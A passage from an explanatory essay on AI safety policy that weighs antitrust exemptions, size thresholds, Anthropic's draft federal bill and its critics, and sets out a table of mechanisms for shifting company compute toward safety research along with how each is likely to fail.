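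Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but executives who meet to discuss compute might also discuss prices or researchers' pay. A narrow exemption could limit their discussions to safety measures and require officials to attend. A law that sets the same minimum for every company would be simpler, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything. Without an exemption or a legal minimum, each company can still publish an audited figure for the share of its resources it gives to safety research and let its rivals respond. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, some rivals slow down if the commitment is credible.

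### Whether the rules favour large companies

Critics say that leading AI companies support regulation because it will protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued after Amodei's November essay that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep others out. He also objected that Amodei said nothing about controlling the officials who would control AI (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

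The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to companies with AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion, and only to models trained with a very large amount of compute. The AI Kill Switch Act has similar thresholds. Neither would impose any requirements on a start-up with $20 million in funding.

Exempting companies below a size threshold answers part of the criticism that these rules favor large companies. A growing company will still cross the threshold eventually, and fixed costs will then consume more of its budget than of a larger rival's. If audits and reports cost $20 million a year, that is 2 percent of a $1 billion research budget but 0.2 percent of a $10 billion one. A safety minimum set as a percentage is fairer because the amount grows with the company. But a developer that hasn't released its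 first model couldn't meet a rule that 70 percent of compute must serve customers, so it would need an exemption or several years to comply.

AI companies don't always lobby for the strictest possible rules. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The bill would also override some state laws. Weak national rules can serve a large company's interests as well as strict ones can, so critics should judge a rule by what it does rather than by whether a company supports it.

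Le Pogam's concern about officials also applies more to some rules than to others. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute share applies equally to every frontier company, while a regulator who judges each company's risk could use that power to punish one the government dislikes. Fist and colleagues would reject any new regulatory system that was likely to concentrate power in a few companies. For safety research, these concerns favour simple percentages and published audits over case-by-case approval, even though a company could meet a percentage by wasting chips instead of doing useful research.

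| Mechanism | What it moves | Who can start it | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise commitment | Compute or staff | Executives or the board | The company changes the terms |
| Audited compute report | Nothing directly, but it exposes a low share | A company or a regulator | Capability work gets a safety label |
| Minimum safety share | Compute | A government | Companies fill the quota with poor research |
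| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly, but they can reveal broken promises | A company or a government | The company restricts what they see |
| Waiting period for new models | Use of the newest model | A company or a government | Teams misuse the exemption for safety work |
| EU resource duty | Staff, money and compute, with no set amount | The EU and companies that sign | A company calls a small amount appropriate |
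| Required tests and audits | Money and staff for passing them | Legislatures | Research that the tests don't cover gets nothing |
| Liability and insurance | Money for preventing harm that victims can claim for | Courts, legislatures and insurers | The harm is too large or too hard to price |
| Compute subsidy | Publicly funded chips | A government | The company withdraws its own chips |
| Agreement between companies | Whatever they agree to move | Companies, probably with government approval | Antitrust law blocks it, or one company cheats |
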